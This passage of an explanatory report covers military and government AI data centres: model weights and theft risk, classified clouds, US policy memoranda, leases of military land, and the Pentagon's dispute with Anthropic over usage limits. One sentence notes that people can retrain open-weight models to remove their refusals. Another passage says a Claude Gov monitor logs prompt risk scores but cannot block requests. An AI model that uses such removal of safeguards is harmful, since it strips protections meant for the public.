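# Military and Government AI Data Centres, and the Security Risks of Advanced AI in Cyber Operations and Weapons Development

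## What military AI computing is, and which risks governments name

Military AI computing means the chips, buildings and networks on which armed forces and intelligence agencies run artificial intelligence. They want it mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Commercial companies build nearly all of these models. A model that helps an army's analysts and programmers could also help someone else attack a computer network or develop a weapon. President Trump wrote in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations".

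### Training a model and running it

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them working. AI runs mainly on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A large AI data centre links many thousands of them so they can share one job. People in the field call this processing capacity "compute".

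Training is the process of making a model. The developer's software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights. It repeats this for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The accelerators use them to calculate an answer to each request. One request takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a service with many users can still keep many accelerators busy day and night.

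Few organisations have the resources to train frontier models. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Janet Egan cited an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that developing a single frontier model in 2028 will take 5 gigawatts of power, more than twice the capacity of the Hoover Dam. Her colleague Michael Depp observed that the US government may not be training frontier models itself but still needs data scientists and software engineers to use them. So a company usually trains the model and the government runs a copy, sometimes customised for its own work. Most military AI data centres therefore run models rather than train them.

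A machine that runs a model must have the model's weights, which are stored as files. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, the files total about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own accelerators without repeating the training or asking the developer. Each new site that runs a model is therefore one more place from which a spy could steal the weights.

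Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. According to the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July and archived by AGORA, one reason for governments to favour such models is that many governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to a closed model's vendor. The drawback is that nobody can recall a model after people download it. A company can cut off a customer of its online service when it sees the customer planning an intrusion, but it cannot cut off people who run the model on their own machines, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals.

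### Why the public service will not do

An ordinary chatbot sends users' text over the internet to a company's data centre, which processes it and may keep a record. Government staff cannot lawfully send classified information there, and if they asked only harmless questions, they would lose much of the benefit. The White House argued in the AI Action Plan that AI is particularly well suited to processing raw intelligence data, and that agencies will therefore probably use it with some of their most sensitive material.

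Relying on a commercial service carries other risks in war, because the service can fail, ration its capacity when demand is high or change its terms of use. A supplier that gives the military access to a model through its own website can also cut off that access, even if it has no plans to do so. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. President Trump went further in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), telling agencies to make sure, through contracts or by other means, that neither a company nor an adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend.

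Espionage is another risk. A data centre that runs a frontier model for an intelligence agency holds both the agency's secrets and the company's model weights, so a foreign intelligence service has two reasons to break in. The White House wants such sites to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which is roughly what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 5. Commercial data centres face spies too, but their owners have to weigh protection against cost and convenience for millions of customers.

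### How governments keep secret computing apart

A classified network is a government network approved for secret information and kept apart from the public internet. The United States has several, including SIPRNet, which carries information up to Secret, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence. Both reach sites around the world over encrypted links.

Much military computing now runs on commercial clouds, that is, on machines that a company owns and rents out. The Pentagon grades these by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the data on them may be. In DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, the Defense Information Systems Agency sets out four levels:

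| Impact Level | What the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information cleared for public release, and some material that needs only minimal access control |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

(The numbering has gaps because the agency merged Levels 1 and 3 of an older scheme into Levels 2 and 4.) A company earns a level by obtaining a provisional authorisation. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that this authorisation allows the company to host the department's work. It covers a single service, not the whole company, so a firm whose storage service has reached Level 6 may still need approval for an AI model it wants to offer alongside it. The levels do not cover Top Secret work, which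 has a higher classification.

A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. Its walls, doors and alarms must meet government standards meant to stop intruders and eavesdroppers, and visitors leave their phones outside. It can be a small reading room or a server hall.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. According to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a person moves data across it by copying the data to a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carrying it over. People use the term loosely, so a cloud that its vendor describes as air-gapped may connect hundreds of government offices to one another and lack only a connection to the internet. An air gap keeps an intruder from reaching an AI model over the internet, but it also keeps the developer from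 updating the model remotely or monitoring how people use it.

A site can have any one of these protections without the others. The Impact Level determines what data a cloud service may hold, SCIF accreditation covers the physical space, and an air gap isolates a system from other networks. None was designed with model weights in mind, a single file that may be worth more to a thief than anything users type.

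### The two American documents

Much of the public argument about military AI computing refers to two US documents. The older is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as a 23-page document written by three officials: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, with a deadline of 180 days.

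The White House called for high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies as part of its measures on infrastructure. In the same programme's measures on international security, it warned, in a passage that CNAS reproduces, that the most powerful AI systems may bring new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It called for the government to test frontier models for these risks.

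The Action Plan is a list of recommendations that neither appropriates money nor creates legal duties. On the day it appeared, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did (Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*).

In NSPM-11, a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, Trump assigned tasks to named cabinet members and agency heads. Many of the tasks had deadlines of 90 or 120 days, which fell in early September and early October. One task was to produce a roadmap for secure AI computing. The addressees include the Secretary of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) records that NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which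 the Biden administration issued in October 2024.

The two presidents differed more over how fast to deploy AI than over its purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found that NSPM-11 kept its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the several layers of review required before an agency could deploy a system. It also judged enforcement of the civil-liberties commitments to be weak, because it depends on commanders and agency heads, with no dedicated oversight body.

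A presidential memorandum binds the agencies under the president, within existing law and the money Congress provides. It gives outsiders no rights they can enforce in court, and a later president can cancel it, as Trump cancelled NSM-25. It affects companies indirectly, through government contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract terms. Agencies are also under orders to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Part of the policy is not public, since the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

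Newer US documents use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. A presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to make this change but left the legal definition alone, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI and national security tend to conflate what a state gains by using AI, what an adversary gains by using it, and what is lost if someone steals a model or destroys a data centre.

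How much a state gains from AI depends largely on whether its data are in order, whether its staff trust the output for good reasons, and whether the model runs on the network where the work happens. An intelligence agency that uses AI to sort intercepted messages faster gains a real benefit, but that benefit is almost no evidence of how dangerous the model would be in other hands.

An adversary might be a rival military, a criminal gang or one person with a grievance. It does not have to steal anything, because an ordinary subscription or an open-weight download may be enough. In the Action Plan, the White House reasoned that because America leads in AI, the risks found in American frontier models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon possess. That is a sensible way to get early warning, but it works only where America leads. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that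 Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use. Testing only American models could therefore miss the most capable open-weight model, though the White House also asked for evaluations of adversaries' systems.

Theft and destruction cause different losses. When a thief copies a model's weights, the owner still has a working model but loses exclusive use of it and control over who uses it and for what. An attacker who cuts the power or wrecks the cooling gains no model, but the forces that relied on the site lose the service, perhaps when they need it most. Stolen weights help a state much more if its own models are far behind than if it could download something nearly as good.

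An army's interest in a model doesn't show that the model would be dangerous in enemy hands, and a model's danger doesn't show that its data centre must withstand a hostile state, though it is easy to assume both. The army may want the model for summarising maintenance reports, which would not help an attacker. Or the model may be dangerous but already free to download, in which case guarding the army's copy protects the secrets on the machine but doesn't keep the capability from anyone. In both cases, the need to protect secrets or maintain service in wartime may still justify the expensive data centre.

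### Uplift and threat assessment

Uplift is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers need a comparison. Suppose they give 100 novices a laboratory task with a search engine alone and 20 succeed, then give another 100 the same search engine and an AI model and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a success rate one and a half times as high. Both figures are correct, though the second sounds more alarming. (The numbers are invented.)

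Measured uplift depends heavily on the comparison group. Testing a model alone on a hard virology question shows what the model knows, but not whether a person could have found the answer in a textbook or could use it in a laboratory. The baseline also changes when a capable open-weight model becomes free to download. People would then have that model anyway, so a slightly better closed model provides less uplift, even though the total help available has grown.

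A threat assessment is a judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is. It considers an actor's capability, intent and opportunity, along with the state of the defences. Uplift directly affects only capability. A criminal gang that already breaks into hospitals for money has the intent and the opportunity, so even a modest uplift could mean more victims. A much larger uplift may add little to the threat from a group that has no laboratory and no way to get materials. AI can also help defenders, because a model that finds a flaw for an intruder can find it for the network's owner too. The threat then depends on whether the owner repairs the flaw before the intruder uses it.

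## Building data centres on military and federal land

The United States is trying to get AI data centres built on government land, mostly with private money. Many military bases have empty ground, and developers struggle to find sites with enough space, enough electricity and no local opposition. The armed forces therefore offer long leases. The tenant pays for the data centre, runs it and can sell computing to other customers. The Air Force doesn't promise to use any of that computing, while the Army may take a share of it as rent.

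### How a lease works

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code allows a military department to lease out "non-excess" land, meaning land it uses little but wants to keep. The U.S. Air Force explains in *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* that the tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. President Trump has pushed the services to use this power for AI. According to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*, he told the Defense, Interior and Energy departments in a July 2025 executive order to find sites, shorten environmental reviews and lease land for projects of at least 100 megawatts.

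A lease begins with a solicitation, a public notice that describes the parcels and invites proposals. Companies submit plans for the building, its power and its water, and state what they will pay. The military service picks the best offer for each site, but the winner gains only the right to negotiate exclusively for the lease. In *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the U.S. Army called its first two choices conditional for this reason. The Army Corps of Engineers, which handles the Army's construction and property, conducts the negotiations and advises on environmental review.

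Once the two sides sign, the company raises the money, builds the data centre, operates it and eventually decommissions it. The Army says this has no upfront cost to taxpayers. That is fair, but the Army gives up the use of the land for decades in return for benefits it has not yet settled.

The Army and the Air Force want different kinds of rent. CoStar reports that the Army prefers payment in kind, so a developer might build infrastructure on the base, supply electricity or give the government computing power. The developer could sell the remaining capacity. The Air Force wants cash at market value in its Alaska offer, though its earlier terms allowed either cash or payment in kind. The page for Edwards Air Force Base in California also mentions sharing revenue to support base gyms and chapels. Analysts told CoStar that payment in kind makes a project's income harder to predict and value.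 Investors also worry about what happens when a lease expires or the rent resets to market value.

The public knows the acreage, the chosen companies, the lease lengths and the target dates, but not how much computing the Army will receive, what that computing is worth in rent, or whether the Army could claim more in a war. Those terms depend on negotiations that were still under way when an Army spokesman wrote to CoStar in 2026.

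### The sites so far

The main military offers appear below. The details come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, the Army's announcement, CoStar, Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) and Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026).

| Offer | Land | Terms | Status |
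|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Parcels at Arnold (Tennessee), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Davis-Monthan (Arizona) and Robins (Georgia) | Up to 50 years | Air Force planned to choose tenants in January 2026 |
| Army, March 2026 | About 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas | 50 years | Carlyle, an investment firm, chosen to negotiate; first operation planned for fiscal 2027 |
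| Army, March 2026 | About 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | 50 years | CyrusOne, a data centre operator that KKR and BlackRock funds own, chosen to negotiate; first operation planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Air Force, April 2026 | 4,700 acres at Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear, Alaska | Cash rent | Proposals due 29 June 2026 |
| Army, November 2026 | Parcels on nine installations | 25 years, with a possible extension | Proposals due 18 January 2027 |

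The land at Edwards totals about 2,000 acres, in parcels along the inside of the base's perimeter. Before the Alaska deadline, CoStar named developers for the Army's two sites but none for the Air Force's. ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026), a Russian trade report from late November, describes the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects as under way but does not mention signed leases. Fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, which leaves Carlyle little time if it has yet to start building.

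The nine installations in the latest Army call are Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal, and the Blue Grass, Tooele and Sierra depots. This time the Army requires every proposal to include a power plant. It prefers a power plant and a data centre together but will consider a power plant alone. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases*, quotes the notice as ruling out "a data center-only" proposal.

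The plant must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Bases buy most of their electricity from that grid, so a storm or a cyberattack on a utility can leave them on emergency generators. During an outage, a plant that normally feeds a data centre could supply the base instead, though the company's customers would presumably lose some of their computing. The Army would get backup power without paying to build the plant. ServerNews notes that most of the parcels have gas pipelines nearby, but a gas plant could meet the 14-day rule only if the pipeline kept working or the operator stored enough fuel on site.

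The Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, is offering land as well. ServerNews reports gigawatt-scale projects by the investment firm Brookfield in Kentucky and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank in Ohio. The department has also selected DC Blox, a data centre company, for a site in South Carolina. That site will connect "behind the meter", taking electricity directly from a nearby power plant instead of the public grid.

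### From megawatts to accelerators

Developers describe a site by its electricity because power usually limits how many chips it can run. The Air Force wants projects that will reach at least 100 megawatts, which CoStar equates to the needs of at least 100,000 households. A rough conversion into accelerators takes two steps:

1. Suppose 100 megawatts is the supply for the whole site, and that cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment use a fifth of it. That leaves 80 megawatts for computing.
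2. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the server's other chips, memory and network equipment, draws 2 kilowatts. Then 80,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 40,000 accelerators.

Both assumptions are round numbers, not specifications for any planned site. If the 100 megawatts covers only the computing equipment, the estimate rises to 50,000 accelerators. If instead each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, closer to an older generation of hardware, the estimate is about 57,000. A gigawatt site would have ten times as many in each case.

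A server with eight current accelerators has enough memory to hold a model with a trillion weights, so the site's 40,000 accelerators could run about 5,000 copies at once, each answering many users. That seems like a lot for one military customer, which may be part of why the services expect tenants to find commercial customers too. The site looks small for training, since Anthropic estimates that training a frontier model in 2028 will take 5 gigawatts, fifty times the site's power.

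### A commercial data centre inside the fence

A data centre on leased military land is not automatically a secure military facility. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* states that private companies will own the buildings, which are mainly for commercial use, and that the service does not require or guarantee any Air Force use of them. An Air Force office that later wanted computing from one of these data centres would have to negotiate a separate agreement.

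On its Edwards page, the Air Force advertises the security of "military-patrolled federal property", but it also says it will try to move the base perimeter so that builders and operators can reach the site without passing through base security. Where it can't move the fence, they will have to meet the base's entry requirements. Moving the fence makes sense for the base, which doesn't want hundreds of contractors at its gates every day, but it puts the data centre outside the barrier that made the location sound secure.

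Guards can't stop an intruder who arrives over the network or a technician who copies files, even at a site far inside the perimeter fence. A data centre for secret work also needs vetted staff, equipment from suppliers the government trusts, and the approvals for classified data. Protecting model weights to Security Level 5 would require much more. These differences in security would show in the lease and the building plans, which would cover who may enter, who controls the machines, which networks connect to them, and whether the government can inspect the hardware.

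The Army's sites could be closer to military data centres because the Army wants some of the computing. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called Fort Bliss "the first hyper-scale data center that the Pentagon has ever done" (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4 bases*). A developer might, for instance, build a separate secure hall for the government beside its commercial ones. But the computing that the Army receives as rent could just as well be ordinary commercial capacity, useful for unclassified work such as maintenance records and training software. The published terms don't specify which kind the Army will receive.

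### The computing roadmap

The White House addressed secure computing in NSPM-11, which gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to produce a roadmap for ensuring that every part of the national security agencies has adequate access to advanced computing. They were to work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency.

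The roadmap should include a set of advanced AI computing facilities with "the appropriate high security requirements" and an AI test range for national security uses, neither of which leasing provides. The memorandum does not define the test range, but the term probably means a controlled setting where agencies can try AI systems on realistic military and intelligence tasks before relying on them. The order does not link the secure facilities to the leased sites, so the government could build its own, rent a protected part of a commercial campus or expand the classified clouds it already uses.

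The roadmap was due on 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether officials delivered it. The memorandum didn't require them to publish it, and a plan for where to put secret computing might well be classified, so the lack of a public copy would be weak evidence that they missed the deadline.

Money is a clearer obstacle. The White House made the facilities and the test range subject to appropriations, so Congress must provide the funds. The House Appropriations Committee approved its $1.07 trillion defence spending bill in June by 34 votes to 27 (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The Senate version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. Agencies could plan with money they already had but could not count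 on new funds to build.

A related order in NSPM-11 may help commercial sites sooner. It gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The help can include sharing intelligence on threats, helping to vet staff and improving the physical and network security of data centres. Companies anywhere in the country could accept it, whether or not they are on leased land.

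### Water, power and neighbours

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States. Cook cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from August 2026 in which about three in five adults opposed new ones in their area. Shortly before the Army's November call, an advocacy group called Veterans for Public Lands asked for a pause on building them on public land. Building on a military base may not spare developers this opposition, because some of the parcels are close to civilians. Nieberg found that one at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that several at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. The Army told bidders to plan local outreach and assess the risk of opposition.

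Water problems may rule out some parcels. ServerNews reports that about 360 acres at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky have a power line but no water supply. At Tooele in Utah, trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, has contaminated the groundwater under one of the three parcels, so a developer can't drill wells there. The Fort Bragg land is undeveloped forest and may also have supply problems. The Air Force requires bidders to explain how they will protect the water and power supplies of the base and the surrounding community, and says it is particularly interested in water-efficient technology.

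People usually fear that a large new electricity customer will push up everyone's bills. Nieberg cites a study for the state of Virginia, which found that data centres could add $14 to $37 a month to a household's energy bill by 2040. The Air Force responds that tenants must obtain and pay for all their own utilities. If a developer builds a dedicated energy source, the base gets first refusal on its power during a grid outage. The Army goes further by demanding on-site generation, which should reduce the strain on the grid. But this also puts a power plant next to the data centre, and a gas-fired one would pollute the air.

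Data centres on bases could also harm readiness, the ability of forces to train and deploy. Bases keep empty land partly as a buffer for firing ranges and low-flying aircraft, and a bright, noisy industrial site could interfere with night training. The services say they offer only underused land, and the Air Force says it will choose proposals that minimise risk to its missions. That approach is reasonable for the next few years, but a 50-year lease ties up the land until the 2070s, and the military may need it before then.

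Most of these replies are demands on bidders, and they will protect a community or a base only if the services write them into the leases and enforce them. The leases for the Army's two chosen sites were still under negotiation in mid-2026.

### Congress and foreign-made parts

John Garamendi, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made the most detailed attempt to impose conditions. His *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would have required the Pentagon to certify a list of facts to Congress at least 90 days before signing any data centre agreement. The list covered much of what the public doesn't know about the Army's deals. The Pentagon would have had to say which military programmes would use the computing and whether the contract required that use. It would also have had to assess water, noise, power and supply-chain risks, and confirm that the forces were unlikely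 to need the land for 50 years.

The committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centres at its June session and then approved its defence bill by 44 votes to 12, as Picon and Davidson (2026) report in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*. It is unclear whether Garamendi's proposal was among the rejected amendments. Later that month, House appropriators added language to their own spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases.

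The committee did adopt an amendment by Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, who said it would keep Chinese components out of data centres on military installations (Quesada, 2026, *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*). The full House passed the bill in July with the provision in it. The provision would bar companies leasing Pentagon land from installing or operating equipment that contains certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors, chipsets and other parts that the Pentagon considers a risk because of where they were made (Newsmax article, reposted by BenLurkin, 2026, as *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*).

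The Army objected both before and after the House vote. In Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), a senior official said that American factories don't yet make some of the necessary components, so a ban could make the data centres difficult to build. In July the Army estimated that more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment was at risk. That seems low, since Bloomberg Law expected companies to spend billions on each project, but the Army may have been counting only the early stages. Another Army official wanted Congress to "incentivize companies to build on secure federal land", according to Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects*.

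The Army's argument is about supply and cost, and doesn't show that the parts are safe. How much the risk matters depends on what the data centre is for. If a site serves only commercial customers and has no connection to the base's networks, a compromised circuit board is mostly the tenant's problem. The problem is much bigger if the site processes Army data or controls the power plant that is meant to keep the base running for 14 days. A narrower rule could apply the ban to those systems and exempt the commercial halls, although inspectors would then have to make sure the two stayed separate.

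The final text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. None of the section headings in its titles on procurement and research refers to a limit on data centres on leased land. But a rule on leases would more naturally belong in the division on military construction, so those headings don't show whether the Mills ban survived. The text was still a bill on that date, and the ban was not yet law.

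### The Mississippi lawsuit

The government has also invoked national security for a data centre that isn't on military land. Elon Musk's company xAI runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, its data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines without the air permit the Clean Air Act requires. By June 2026 xAI had 57 turbines at Southaven, up from 18 the summer before, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

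On 15 June the Justice Department asked the federal court to let it join the case and to dismiss it, according to Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Department of Justice Files Intervention in NAACP's Challenge*. The department argued that the turbines power a data centre "critical to the economy" and to the US military, AP reported. Drawing on a briefing from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, it wrote that the continued availability of Grok, xAI's chatbot, "is a matter of paramount national security". A lawyer at Earthjustice, an environmental law group which represents the NAACP, called the filing an attempt to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution laws. Both statements appear in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*.

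The Justice Department's argument does not show that the military needs these particular turbines. The Pentagon may well depend on Grok, but it could run a copy of the finished model elsewhere, and for classified work it has to. The department would have to show that the military relies on computing at Colossus 2 that xAI couldn't provide elsewhere, or that a delay in training the next version would do real harm. Even then, xAI could in principle obtain a permit and fit pollution controls while keeping the data centre running.

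On 20 October 2026, the judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and ten days later denied xAI's motion to dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The NAACP can now pursue its claim that the turbines are illegal. It wants the court to stop xAI from running them without a permit, order better pollution controls and impose penalties for each day of violation.

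## Running commercial AI models on classified networks

Several organisations share control of a commercial model on a classified network. A developer trains it, a cloud company or defence contractor usually supplies the machines, and government officials decide whether the system may handle secret data. The most detailed public account of this arrangement is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit over Anthropic's model, Claude. Much of the order's technical detail comes from Anthropic's own sworn statements, which the government didn't rebut.

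### From the developer to the classified user

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms. Those partners accepted a usage policy, a contractual list of prohibited uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

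Anthropic and its Claude service needed separate approvals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, authorised Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 and for FedRAMP High, the top grade in the federal security review of cloud services. These authorisations for Claude do not cover classified data. Running a model inside a SCIF requires approval for both the room and the computer system.

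Anthropic then gives the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Someone has to bring the weights into an isolated cloud region, typically on encrypted drives or over a one-way link. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model before anyone uses it operationally. They write prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with human and model baselines. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

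These tests are one reason a classified version may lag behind the public one. A developer can't patch a model the way it patches ordinary software. It trains a new model to replace the old one, and the testing starts again. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and the government takes three months to move and test each one. Classified users would then always be one or two versions behind, even if nobody wasted a day. (The numbers are invented.)

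Users can also have a recent model without the tools that make it useful. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, and complained that GenAI.mil had no connection to the email inbox and no API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Connecting a model to other systems is probably harder on a classified network, because each link between a model and a store of secret data needs its own approval. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the defence and intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing so that they could bring in new models quickly and close the gap with the public versions.

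Once the model is running, Anthropic can't see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block a request. The company also can't alter the model or shut it down, according to the evidence before the California court. The Pentagon can remove it, and presumably the cloud company could too, since its staff operate the machines. So if someone on a classified network breaks the usage policy, Anthropic will probably not find out unless it is told.

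### Where the models run

The large cloud companies sell space in classified regions, which are groups of data centres they keep apart from their public ones. An agency that already stores its data in such a region can run a model beside it without building anything. In June 2026 Amazon launched a Secret cloud for defence contractors' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). Amazon also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The credits are a discount, so their value is a poor guide to what the agencies spend. They may also make it harder for the agencies to leave Amazon once they have built their systems there.

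CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to the biggest AI developers, is trying to put its commercial platform inside buildings that already have SCIF accreditation. It announced the service in July 2026 with Leidos, a defence contractor. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and fitting the service to each agency's work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The arrangement gives agencies another source of computing besides the older cloud companies, and brings in customers for CoreWeave beyond the few that provide most of its business.

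Constantin thinks clearance, not chips, holds back such services. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also worries about chips. "We don't have the capacity," he said in September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Stanley wants staff to pick models no larger than a task needs, which would reduce the cost of running them. Both could be right, since an agency may be short of accelerators and still have to leave some idle while it waits for accreditation.

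Forces in the field may have no reliable link to a distant data centre. Anduril, a weapons company, and Amazon are developing mobile data centres for these forces (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). A mobile unit can keep working when an enemy jams communications, but it holds far fewer accelerators than a fixed data centre, so it will serve fewer users or run smaller models. It is also easier to capture, along with any model weights stored in it.

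### How many people use them, and who pays

The best official figures cover unclassified use. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary whom Harper quotes, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and that about half a million used it "pretty much every day". When the administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly on models built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and others in the department.

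GenAI.mil runs on a network for controlled unclassified information. Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict information to named people. He gave no user numbers for those networks. Some classified users already have frontier models through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and directing operations. Harper separately reported that Maven had more than 100,000 users, but that figure doesn't measure how many people use a frontier model on classified data.

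It has become harder to learn who is in charge of this work. The Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its website names only two leaders. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found in November that Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who directs the Maven programme.

Funding is also uncertain. Most AI software for military commands is paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover training and repairs, and the 2026 war with Iran drained them. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the White House's emergency budget request in June included $67.1 billion for defence but no dedicated money for the AI software its directives require. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Lackey's company,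 Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands, an interest he discloses, but his point about the request is easy to check. Without a dedicated line, agencies may still be able to pay for AI software, but it has to compete with flight hours and exercises for the same funds.

### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for military customers already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

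In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the provision. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The California court later found the two threats hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

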